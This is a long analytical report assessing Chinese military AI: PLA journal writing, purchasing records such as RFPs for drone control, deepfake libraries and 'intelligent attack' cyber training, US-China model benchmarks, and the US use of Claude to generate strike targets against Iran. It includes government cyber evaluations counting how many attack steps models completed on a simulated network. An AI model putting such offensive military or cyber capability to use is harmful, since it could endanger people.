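Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, asks whether the PLA is too optimistic. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel writing in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, reviewed all of the roughly 370 theory articles that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Because he did not select them by topic, he could show how common the subject was, and 132 of them, or 36 percent, mentioned intelligentization or military AI. (He is wrong that the idea was absent from the 2017 congress.)

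Some of the articles do seem to overrate AI. They predicted that it would first answer commanders' questions about past wars, then write entire battle plans, and finally dominate decisions in combat. One argument was that AI had beaten 90 percent of test-takers on the American bar exam and would probably surpass most commanders too. But the bar exam has known rules and honest questions, so a high score doesn't show that AI can handle an enemy who hides information and lies.

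Takagi's answer is more mixed than his title suggests. He found the PLA "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits, including false data and weapons that escape control. PLA writers were betting that future AI would change the nature of war enough to make many present problems irrelevant. He compares them to the theorists of the 1920s who wrongly thought bombers alone could win wars. But he also recalls that Germany developed its ideas for fast armored warfare while tanks were still primitive, and used those ideas to defeat France in 1940.

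### Are the published doubts sincere?

An author may describe a weakness to get money to fix it. In one of Bresnick's examples, the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were inferior and asked the state to fund companies that made parts for better ones. His complaint may be accurate, but he stood to gain from it, as the US Air Force did from high estimates of Soviet bombers. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy had less to gain by reporting that the military still kept data on paper.

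Chinese authors could also be trying to make Americans complacent. Bresnick thinks this unlikely, because they were writing mainly for other Chinese specialists, whom they would have misled as well. The same authors also predicted that AI could help China overtake the United States, which would be a strange thing to write if they wanted to reassure Americans. Secrecy is a better reason for caution. Many of the authors could not have known about the most advanced programs, and those who did could not have written about them, so their silence is weak evidence about what China has hidden.

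A stronger objection is that China has often met its modernization goals. In November 2020 the defense ministry announced that the PLA had "basically achieved" mechanization, as Xi had asked. The ministry was judging its own work against a vague standard, but other evidence is firmer. China fielded a hypersonic glider before the United States did, and enlarged its nuclear arsenal much faster than the Pentagon expected. Chinese companies' AI models came within months of the best American ones. A Chinese goal is therefore a reason to expect serious effort and some success, but outsiders still need other evidence, such as purchasing records, to learn how far the work has gone.

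### Recent wars and the 2026 plan

Chinese analysts have studied recent wars in which AI sped up the fighting. According to Yuan, in *China and AI-Military Integration*, they see a historic chance to "overtake on a curve," as a racing driver passes a rival on a bend. A PLA general had used the same phrase in 2017, so these wars may have mostly reinforced an existing belief. The lessons also depend on who draws them. When 13 drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria, Russian troops took control of six of them. One Chinese author saw this as an early example of seizing the enemy's "brain," but another reader might have concluded that even a small armed group could now attack an air base.

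By late 2025, AI-assisted command was still a distant goal. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers still worried about unreliable data, bias, political risk and a shortage of talent. She also concludes that outsiders lack the reliable information needed to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI.

China's legislature approved a new five-year plan in March 2026. FPRI (2026), an American think tank, compares the plan's importance to that of the US National Security Strategy. USCC's *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, explains that such plans contain both specific targets and broad goals. The defense chapters contain only broad goals for AI. In the translation published by WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, China promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent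 combat forces and counter-capabilities" and to build an "intelligent military system." The plan sets a target of about 100 zero-carbon industrial parks, but no figure or deadline for military AI. This omission is weak evidence of low ambition, since China would probably keep such figures secret.

Janes thinks China's new five-year plan prioritizes intelligentized warfare. Tang writes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that the references to unmanned and intelligent warfare and to military data are new for a five-year plan under Xi. The drafters also want faster "green channels" for bringing civilian technology into the PLA. Tang sees this as a sign of trouble, because Xi has pushed for civilian participation since 2017 and the leadership would not need exceptional measures if the ordinary ones had worked.

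Yet Tang also warns that the PLA could make a "significant leap" if it carries out this plan better than earlier ones. New regulations and purges of senior officers may make it harder for commanders to ignore instructions. The warning is closer to an estimate of what is possible than of what is probable, since Tang argues that military planners should always assume a capable adversary. Tang adds that five-year plans always include goals that China does not fully meet on time.

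## What do Chinese military purchasing records show?

Purchasing records show what PLA units have tried to buy. They supplement strategy documents, which describe what Chinese leaders want the PLA to become. Researchers rely mainly on requests for proposals (RFPs), in which a buyer says what it wants and invites bids, and contract awards, which record the buyer's choice of supplier. Neither shows that a supplier delivered a product or that the product works.

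### What the PLA publishes

The PLA posts purchasing notices online partly to attract companies that have never worked with it. For *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 notices that military units and state-owned defense companies published between the end of March and the beginning of December 2020. The notices covered items ranging from toilet seats to armed drones.

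| Kind of notice | Number | Share that was confidential or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contract awards | 21,086 | 12% |
| Inquiries | 12,931 | 5% |
| Invitations to bid | 10,691 | 30% |
| Requirements | 5,620 | 52% |
| Changes and cancellations | 2,845 | 25% |
| Other | 13,034 | 48% |

Most of the awards were public, but fewer than half of the requirements were. Requirements describe what units need, and the PLA probably keeps the most sensitive ones secret, so the public notices are a poor guide to its most advanced projects.

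Purchasing records don't cover all of the Chinese military's AI work. The largest programs are probably secret, and an officer can download a free AI model without buying anything. The records that do exist can also be hard to check. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) quote requests for proposals that are no longer online, and they do not cite individual notices because the material is sensitive. Readers have to trust their account or write to them for the sources. The 2020 study is easier to check because CSET released all 343 of its AI contract notices in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

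### Counting AI purchases

CSET has published three large studies of these records. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 2020 purchasing notices for AI contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues examined requests for proposals from the same two years.

| Study | AI-related documents | Period | Contracts with a stated price |
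|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 343 awards | April–November 2020 | 205, worth about $49 million |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 awards | January 2023–December 2024 | 2,090, worth $535.5 million |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 RFPs | January 2023–December 2024 | No total given |

The second study covers a longer period and defines AI much more broadly than the first, so the eightfold difference between the first two rows does not show that the PLA's AI purchases grew that much. For the 2020 study, the researchers searched 18,354 public contracts for 14 terms, such as "algorithm" and "unmanned." They found 523 contracts and removed 180 that had little to do with AI, including some for military education. The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the contracts searched.

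McFaul and colleagues also counted systems for collecting and processing data. Their keywords for project titles included "data," "software" and "server." They had a language model classify each notice separately, and a person settled any disagreement. This method catches AI projects with vague titles, but it may also include ordinary databases. The Dutch company Datenna used a much narrower test in *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025). It searched more than 850,000 records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent" and found 1,617 notices.

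Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 AI-related awards from May through December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a 20 percent increase, though they report it as 16 percent. The total stated value rose by 12.5 percent. They could not compare the full years because they were missing a set of contracts from early 2023.

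Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 RFPs would not give a success rate. The RFP collection includes both early announcements that a unit intends to buy something and formal invitations to bid, so one purchase may appear more than once. Some awards also never become public.

### Small contracts for many uses

The largest buyer of AI in the 2020 records was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of rockets, satellites and drones, which awarded 82 of the 343 contracts. So some of what are described as PLA contracts were for parts or software that one defense company bought from another. The Strategic Support Force, then in charge of space, cyber and electronic warfare, awarded 65 contracts, the army 58 and the navy 51.

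About 35 percent of the 343 contracts were for unmanned or autonomous vehicles, and 18 percent were for intelligence and surveillance. Another 11 percent were for maintenance and logistics, such as software that predicts when equipment will fail. Command systems and automatic target recognition accounted for only 4 percent each. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the PLA's most important command projects are secret, so these small shares do not show that it cared little about either area.

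The RFPs from 2023 and 2024 show in more detail what units wanted. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many were for finding submarines, by recognizing them in sonar data or by mapping the temperature, salinity and background noise of the sea. Others were for software to combine satellite images, video and radar, or to predict social unrest from news and social media. One unit wanted a library of images, video and audio for making deepfakes, with material in at least ten languages.

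Other requests were more mundane, such as license plate readers for PLA bases and software to search phones for signs of gambling. Some notices were too vague to classify with confidence. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a camera detects, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI. Probasco and colleagues included such doubtful cases. They did not count the RFPs for each use, so their examples show the range of the PLA's interests better than its priorities.

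Most of the purchases were small. In 2020, AI contracts with known prices ranged from $1,300 for an alarm to $3 million for a system that managed drone data, and averaged $240,000. The average in 2023 and 2024 was about $256,000. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. Many buyers wanted the work finished within three to six months, which suggests that they were testing prototypes.

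Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They multiplied an equipment budget of about $86 billion by 1.9 percent, AI's share of public contracts. This assumes that AI contracts were, on average, as large as other equipment contracts. At $240,000 each, the 343 AI contracts would have cost about $82 million, or roughly $120 million over a full year. The public records leave out secret programs, so the PLA could still have spent more than $1.6 billion, but the records do not support that figure as a minimum.

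### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of combining civilian and military resources, partly by opening defense work to ordinary companies and universities. The Chinese leader Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy. American officials worry that it gives the PLA access to everything Chinese technology companies invent.

McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organizations that won at least two AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these 243 companies were founded after 2010.

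The money went mainly to older suppliers. State-owned companies won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the newer group and $43.4 million for research institutions. Contracts averaged about $747,000 for state-owned companies and $170,000 for the newer group. The most successful state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts. The only company without reported state ownership to win at least 20 was iFlytek Digital, which sells speech recognition and translation software.

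These figures support the claim that civilian companies can now win PLA contracts for AI. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that the figures do not show that military-civil fusion is the reason. Young companies make much of the world's AI software, so a military that wanted it would probably buy from them under any policy. Some of the 243 companies almost certainly have state ties that they do not advertise. Military-civil fusion has also left barriers in place, since many RFPs require bidders to have been in business for at least three years.

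Civilian universities also won military contracts. East China Normal University, which an Australian register of Chinese universities rated a low security risk, won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings. Contracts like these make it hard for foreign universities to know which Chinese partners do military work.

### DeepSeek and American chips

PLA units have also asked for AI models that civilian laboratories developed. The best known come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that started in 2023 and lets anyone download its models. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA notices from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one that mentioned Qwen, from the internet company Alibaba (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published the same month, reported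 "dozens" of notices naming DeepSeek over six months. It also reported that the PLA's purchasing site carried around 25,000 notices a day in total, which is hard to believe because CSET collected about 270 a day in 2020.

The requests covered both office work and combat. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) describes a request for a system that would translate, write documents and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third wanted it for a cyber training system that could carry out "intelligent attack."

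The notices may understate how much the PLA uses these models, because units can download them for free. They may also overstate it if some buyers named DeepSeek because it was politically fashionable. Its founder had met Xi in February 2025, and Chinese writers praised its models as a sign of national independence.

There is some evidence of real use, though little of it concerns combat units. A senior engineer at the institute that designs China's J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. BusinessWorld reported that Beihang University, which does military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to respond to small aircraft. The patent does not show that a working swarm exists. Some PLA researchers warned that one DeepSeek model could assign targets too aggressively.

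McFaul and Bresnick argue that China's access to American chips helps the PLA, in part indirectly. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and PLA units then asked for those models. New export controls could slow the development of future models, but they could not take back those that Chinese units already have.

PLA units also try to get the chips themselves. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of RFPs from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In July 2024 one unit tried to rent time on a supercomputer and insisted that the supplier be able to provide chips from Nvidia, the American chip designer. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but these requests show that some units wanted them.

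McFaul and Bresnick write in a heading that the PLA "is acquiring" these chips, but their examples are requests. They also say they cannot assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. Many other notices require Chinese technology. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, relies mainly on processors from the Chinese company Huawei.

### Following one request

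In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US export rules barred from sale to China. It wanted to run DeepSeek and Qwen models on them for research, apparently into how objects appear on radar and infrared sensors. The table shows the steps that would lead from this request to military use.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it | What McFaul and Bresnick report |
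|---|---|---|
| Request | An RFP | The laboratory asked for 16 chips |
| Award | A notice naming the winning supplier | Nothing |
| Delivery | An inspection record, or a paper describing work done on the chips | Nothing |
| Fielding | A radar or missile unit receives a product of the research | Nothing |
| Use | Training records, exercises or combat | Nothing |

The RFP is good evidence that the laboratory wanted American chips for a military purpose. An award would show that a supplier had promised to provide them, but the supplier might still fail to get them past the export controls. Even delivery would not show that the laboratory had built a weapon with them. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary AI servers. They are enough to run models of this kind but far too few to train a leading one.

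Outsiders can occasionally follow a product from sale to use. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues report that the Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. These flights are strong evidence that the drone works and that crews can operate it, but they reveal little about its AI, because people can fly such missions by remote control.

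Parades and air shows are weaker evidence than purchasing records. China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented ten combat systems that it said used AI, according to Defense One (2025). Exhibitors at air shows are trying to sell weapons, and a vehicle in a parade does not have to navigate on its own or recognize an enemy. Pictures of software can be even less informative. Fedasiuk and colleagues reproduce an image of a simulated battle in the Taiwan Strait that a Chinese institute made with an $80 computer game.

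Satellite photographs revealed China's new missile silos, but they cannot show what software a ship or command post is running. Reports from exercises could help if they recorded which unit used a system, how often it failed and whether the opposing side tried to fool it. Training is probably one of the first areas where AI reached ordinary units, since unreliable software is safer to test in a war game than in a weapon. One supplier, Beijing Magicode, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations, though it has a commercial incentive to make that claim.

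Evidence of failure is also hard to find, because neither a supplier that delivers useless software nor the officer who bought it has any reason to announce it. The 2020 collection includes 2,845 changes and cancellations, so some purchases did not go as planned, but these notices cover all kinds of goods and may include minor corrections.

### Corruption and the purges

Corruption makes a contract award weaker evidence that the product works. An official who takes bribes may choose the wrong supplier or accept equipment that fails its tests. In July 2023, the PLA department in charge of buying equipment asked the public for tips about corrupt purchases made since October 2017, a period that includes all the contracts in CSET's first study. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for much of that time, lost his job as defense minister in October 2023. The Communist Party expelled him for bribery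 in 2024.

The investigations could have slowed purchasing by making officials afraid to sign contracts. The public AI records show no such slowdown. Awards rose by 20 percent from the last eight months of 2023 to the same months of 2024. But officials under scrutiny may have made more of their purchases through open bidding, which would raise the number of public notices even if the PLA was buying no more than before. These small contracts are also weak evidence about the large secret programs, where there was more money to steal. In the long run, the purges could help the PLA if honest officials replace corrupt ones, or harm it if the replacements are chosen more for loyalty than for technical knowledge.

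### Is the strategy working?

In March 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul summarized their research in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal*, subtitled "The PLA's Tech Strategy Is Working." They wrote that Chinese state media might oversell new systems but that "the PLA is delivering."

They had several reasons. PLA units were requesting AI for almost every kind of military work, and they wanted it quickly. Civilian companies gave them access to fast-moving industries such as robotics. The projects were cheap enough that many could fail, and officers would learn from those that did. Small improvements could add up without a breakthrough. This is a plausible way to modernize an army, and the short deadlines and small budgets in the RFPs fit it well.

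The records support the claim that the PLA is experimenting widely and has attracted new suppliers, but they do not show that it has become better at fighting. The authors wrote that the PLA was delivering, but they followed this claim with drone swarms that it "is developing" and robots that it was asking manufacturers to build. *China's Military AI Wish List*, published a month earlier by the same three authors, was more careful, stating that the RFPs "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted."

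A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose that the 9,000 RFPs were all for different products, that 60 percent led to a contract and that 70 percent of those contracts produced something that worked. If 30 percent of the working products reached military units and half of those units used them regularly, the PLA would have about 570 AI products in use. If the four percentages were instead 30, 40, 10 and 30, it would have about 32. Nothing in the RFPs rules out either set of percentages. Products also differ in importance, and one program that reliably found American submarines would matter more than hundreds that translated documents.

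The PLA could also be further ahead than the public records suggest, because the records leave out secret programs and free software. The *Foreign Affairs* article said that the American military still had important advantages and that the PLA lacked combat experience and some of the data it needed to train AI. It did not claim that China had overtaken the United States. Bresnick had stressed such problems in an earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024). The later article puts more weight on Chinese progress, but the two are compatible, since an army can experiment energetically and still have trouble using the results.

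Repeat orders would be better evidence that the strategy is working. A unit that buys a small trial version and later orders hundreds of copies has probably found it useful. But successful suppliers can receive later contracts by private invitation, so many of these orders may never become public. Contracts to repair or upgrade an AI system would also be useful evidence, because they imply that somebody already has one. McFaul and colleagues treated titles containing "maintenance" as unrelated to AI in their keyword test, so their collection may leave out some of the best evidence of use.

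## How do the two militaries compare in AI?

The United States leads China in AI models, computing power and documented use of AI in war. China leads in manufacturing, which may matter more once both militaries have AI good enough to guide a drone. Most available figures describe the two countries' companies and economies, so they are better evidence of what each military could draw on than of what its units can do.

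### Models: a few percent or several months?

A widely repeated figure for the American lead in AI models, 2.7 percent, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey. It is the gap between the top American and Chinese scores on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

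Arena's scores resemble chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure has no such meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it to 1.6 percent without changing any votes.

Percentages from different tests can also conflict. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. Stanford's figure was already 2.7 percent in March, so Stanford and Bloomberg were probably measuring different things.

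Other evaluators measure how long ago American models matched the newest Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A small difference in scores can mean a long delay. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on the index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, which is 5 percent lower. The best score had been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the 7.4-point gap equaled about six months of progress. The lag is longer when measured from the date an American model first reached DeepSeek-V3.2's score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 in March 2025, eight months before DeepSeek-V3.2 came out.

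The choice of tests matters too. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had made it look only about two months behind. These are some of CAISI's scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (American) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
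| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public tasks) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The mathematics test is so easy for both models that it can barely measure any difference between them. Developers may also have trained their models on questions from public tests, which is harder to do with the puzzles and PortBench.

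CAISI combined the scores by estimating how hard each task was and how able each model was, much as examiners do for students. On its scale, GPT-5.5 has more than 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 99 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can do better by less than one percentage point. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a large or small difference in scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, but it chose its tests before it had the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

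In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten leading American models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Specialists thought the United States still led. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, thought the American lead had narrowed to perhaps three to five months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, probably six, and suspected that the model did better on tests than in practical work.

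British and American government testers then gave Kimi K3 tasks closer to military ones in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, the best American models gained the ability to run any code they chose on the target in about 20, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers used only a few benchmarks, and the simulated network had no defenders, but these results contradict the claim that China had erased the lead.

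Percentages and months of lag are both poor measures of military strength. The tests don't include jamming or an enemy planting false information, and a military may be using a model that is years old. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told ChinaTalk that it was not clear whether better AI brings a proportional gain in national security.

### Chips, money and people

Analysts estimate a country's computing power by working out who owns or hosts the advanced chips. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's most advanced AI computing power and China has 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by the chips' electricity use. China's exact share is uncertain, but the United States clearly leads.

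Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close this gap soon. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Even within China, Nvidia had 34 percent of the market for data-center AI chips in the first half of 2026, while Huawei had 28 percent (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

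Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting chips abroad and by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Both are getting harder, because a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the renting and American companies have become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Z.AI is behind schedule with its next major model, and that Moonshot might release major models every 12 months instead of every six if it lost all its overseas computing. That change alone would make Moonshot's newest model about three months older on average. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

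The shortage of chips affects Chinese AI laboratories more than PLA units. Stanford HAI estimates that the world has computing power equal to about 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even a tenth of that would equal 1.7 million H100s, and the PLA laboratory that tried to buy H100s in 2025 wanted 16. China probably has plenty of computing power to run AI for its armed forces, even if it has too little to train the best models.

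Investment figures also cover mainly civilian AI. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. These totals exclude Chinese state funds, which complicates the comparison, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026).

Evidence on military AI spending is much weaker. The estimate that AI receives 1 percent of the American defense budget implies billions of dollars a year, while the PLA's published AI contracts with stated prices came to about $268 million a year in 2023 and 2024. Dividing one figure by the other would greatly exaggerate the American lead, because the American figure is based on the whole defense budget and the Chinese figure includes only contracts that outsiders can see. The United States probably spends more, since its defense budget is much larger, but nobody can work out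 the ratio from public records.

Neither country has a clear lead in AI talent. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's index, reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. This decline could hurt the United States in the future, but the figure counts arrivals, not specialists already there. China files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. These figures don't measure how many officers and engineers can make AI work in a military unit. PLA researchers have complained of a shortage of such people, and American specialists say the Pentagon also has too few.

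### AI in the Iran campaign

The best evidence of American military use of AI comes from Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US command for the Middle East used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officers used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System software. The pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon counted 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

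This is strong evidence that American forces have adopted AI for an important wartime task, but weaker evidence that AI made the strikes more effective. The figures do not show how many of the targets were already on planners' lists, how many of the AI's suggestions officers rejected or how many strikes hit the wrong place. American forces also had better sensors and weapons than in 2003, so AI may explain only part of the faster pace.

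Iran is also a much weaker opponent than China. The PLA's idea of systems warfare includes attacks on data links and command centers, and a system like Maven depends on both.

China has fought no comparable recent war that outsiders could learn from. The closest evidence is the Rocket Force's TB-001 drone flights near Japan and Taiwan and the PLA's requests for DeepSeek models to help command unmanned vehicles. Neither shows Chinese forces using AI to choose targets in combat, but they may still be able to, since a country at peace has few chances to demonstrate such a system.

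The United States also leads in combat data. American forces now have records of what their software recommended in Iran and what happened next, and they have helped Ukraine combine satellite images, radio signals and Russian phone records to guide its commanders. The PLA has to rely mostly on exercises. However, the records from Iran may be of limited use in a naval war around Taiwan.

### Drones and swarms

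China's best claim to a lead is its manufacturing. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, and its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. These are indirect measures, because factory robots are not weapons and commercial drones must be modified to survive jamming. But they suggest that China could expand drone production faster than the United States in a long war.

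The war in Ukraine shows how AI can make such drones more valuable. Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that elite Ukrainian pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 percent of the time and average ones perhaps 15 to 20 percent. When AI steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is worst, the hit rate exceeds 80 percent, and a pilot needs only about 30 minutes of training. At these rates, an army with average pilots would need 500 to 670 drones to hit 100 targets, but fewer than 125 with AI guidance.

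Good guidance software can therefore be worth as much as a fourfold increase in production. It could cancel out much of China's industrial advantage if only the United States had it, but if both countries had it, the one with more factories would gain most. Both probably can have it, because recognizing a vehicle and steering toward it does not take a leading AI model. The comparison with Ukraine is limited, however, because most of the small drones used there could not cross the Taiwan Strait on their own.

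Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, are harder to compare. The PLA's request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft does not show that anyone built one. Horowitz pointed out that armies may have good reason to avoid swarms, since an enemy can jam or hack the signals between drones. One person might instead oversee 50 drones that each find their own way over the last two kilometers. A large swarm at a display is therefore poor evidence of strength in war, and an army without swarms is not necessarily behind.

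### From invention to use

The case for an American lead is that the Pentagon can build on the best models and chips and has used AI in a real campaign. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the Pentagon will have a strategic advantage as long as American companies lead in frontier models, but that access to these models is necessary but not enough, because the armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy them.

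The case for a Chinese lead is that models a few months behind American ones may be good enough, and that China can put them into far more machines. The government can also direct companies to work on military problems, though the "green channels" in its latest five-year plan suggest this has been slow.

Horowitz's work on adoption explains why the American advantages might not be decisive. In the interview with ChinaTalk, he said the history of military innovation shows that a technical breakthrough doesn't guarantee adoption by a government. To adopt a technology, a military has to pay for it, reorganize units around it and train people to use it. Horowitz feared that American companies would make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy, old budgeting systems and disputes with Congress held the government back. "Maybe the PRC will get there later, but adopt the upside faster," he said.

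Some evidence supports Horowitz's worry about slow adoption in the United States. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They warn that AI could stay confined to a handful of offices that adopted it early. The Iran campaign shows that one American command can use AI heavily, but adoption could still be slow elsewhere. Horowitz also worried that China might adopt AI faster, but he offered no evidence that this was happening.

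Adopting AI quickly is not always an advantage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), which is mainly about nuclear weapons, describes "hype periods" when people overestimate a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Later there may be "trust gaps," when they underestimate it. A military that buys AI during a hype period could have more of it than its rival and still fight worse.

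### Which claims hold up?

| Claim | Verdict on public evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones | Supported | CAISI and Epoch AI both find a lag of several months |
| China had erased the American lead in models by July 2026 | Contradicted | Kimi K3 did far worse than American models on cyber tasks |
| The United States has much more AI computing power | Supported | Estimates of China's share run from 11 to 15 percent |
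| American forces have used AI on a large scale in war | Supported | The Iran campaign |
| AI made American strikes in Iran more accurate | Untestable | The published figures cover speed and volume, not errors |
| China could outproduce the United States in small drones | Supported for industry | Evidence on military drones is thinner |
| The PLA adopts AI faster than the American military | Untestable | Purchasing records do not show what Chinese units use |
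| China is already ahead in military AI overall | Untestable, with little evidence for it | Nobody outside the PLA can measure how well it uses AI |
| The American lead in models gives the United States a stronger military | Untestable | The two have not fought, and Iran is a poor stand-in for China |

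## Do Chinese analysts overestimate American military AI?

Chinese military writers have believed for about a decade that the United States is ahead in military AI. They are right about models, computing power and wartime experience. But before 2020 they tended to credit American forces with more AI than those forces were publicly known to have.

### A missile gap in Chinese journals

Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (CSET, 2020) examines 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense industry engineers and academics at leading universities. Fedasiuk preferred these articles to national plans because the plans are a poor guide to what engineers are building, and skeptics can dismiss them as "cheap talk." He assessed the articles' arguments about how AI would change military capabilities and affect strategic stability, a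 situation in which neither side thinks it would gain by striking first.

He found that the authors tended to overestimate American military AI compared with open-source reporting, and he thought their discussions resembled American fears of a missile gap. They worried that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose Chinese command systems to attack or leave China too little time to respond. They were thinking mainly of three technologies: the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can recognize its target with little outside guidance; software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks; and software that trains commanders and helps them make decisions.

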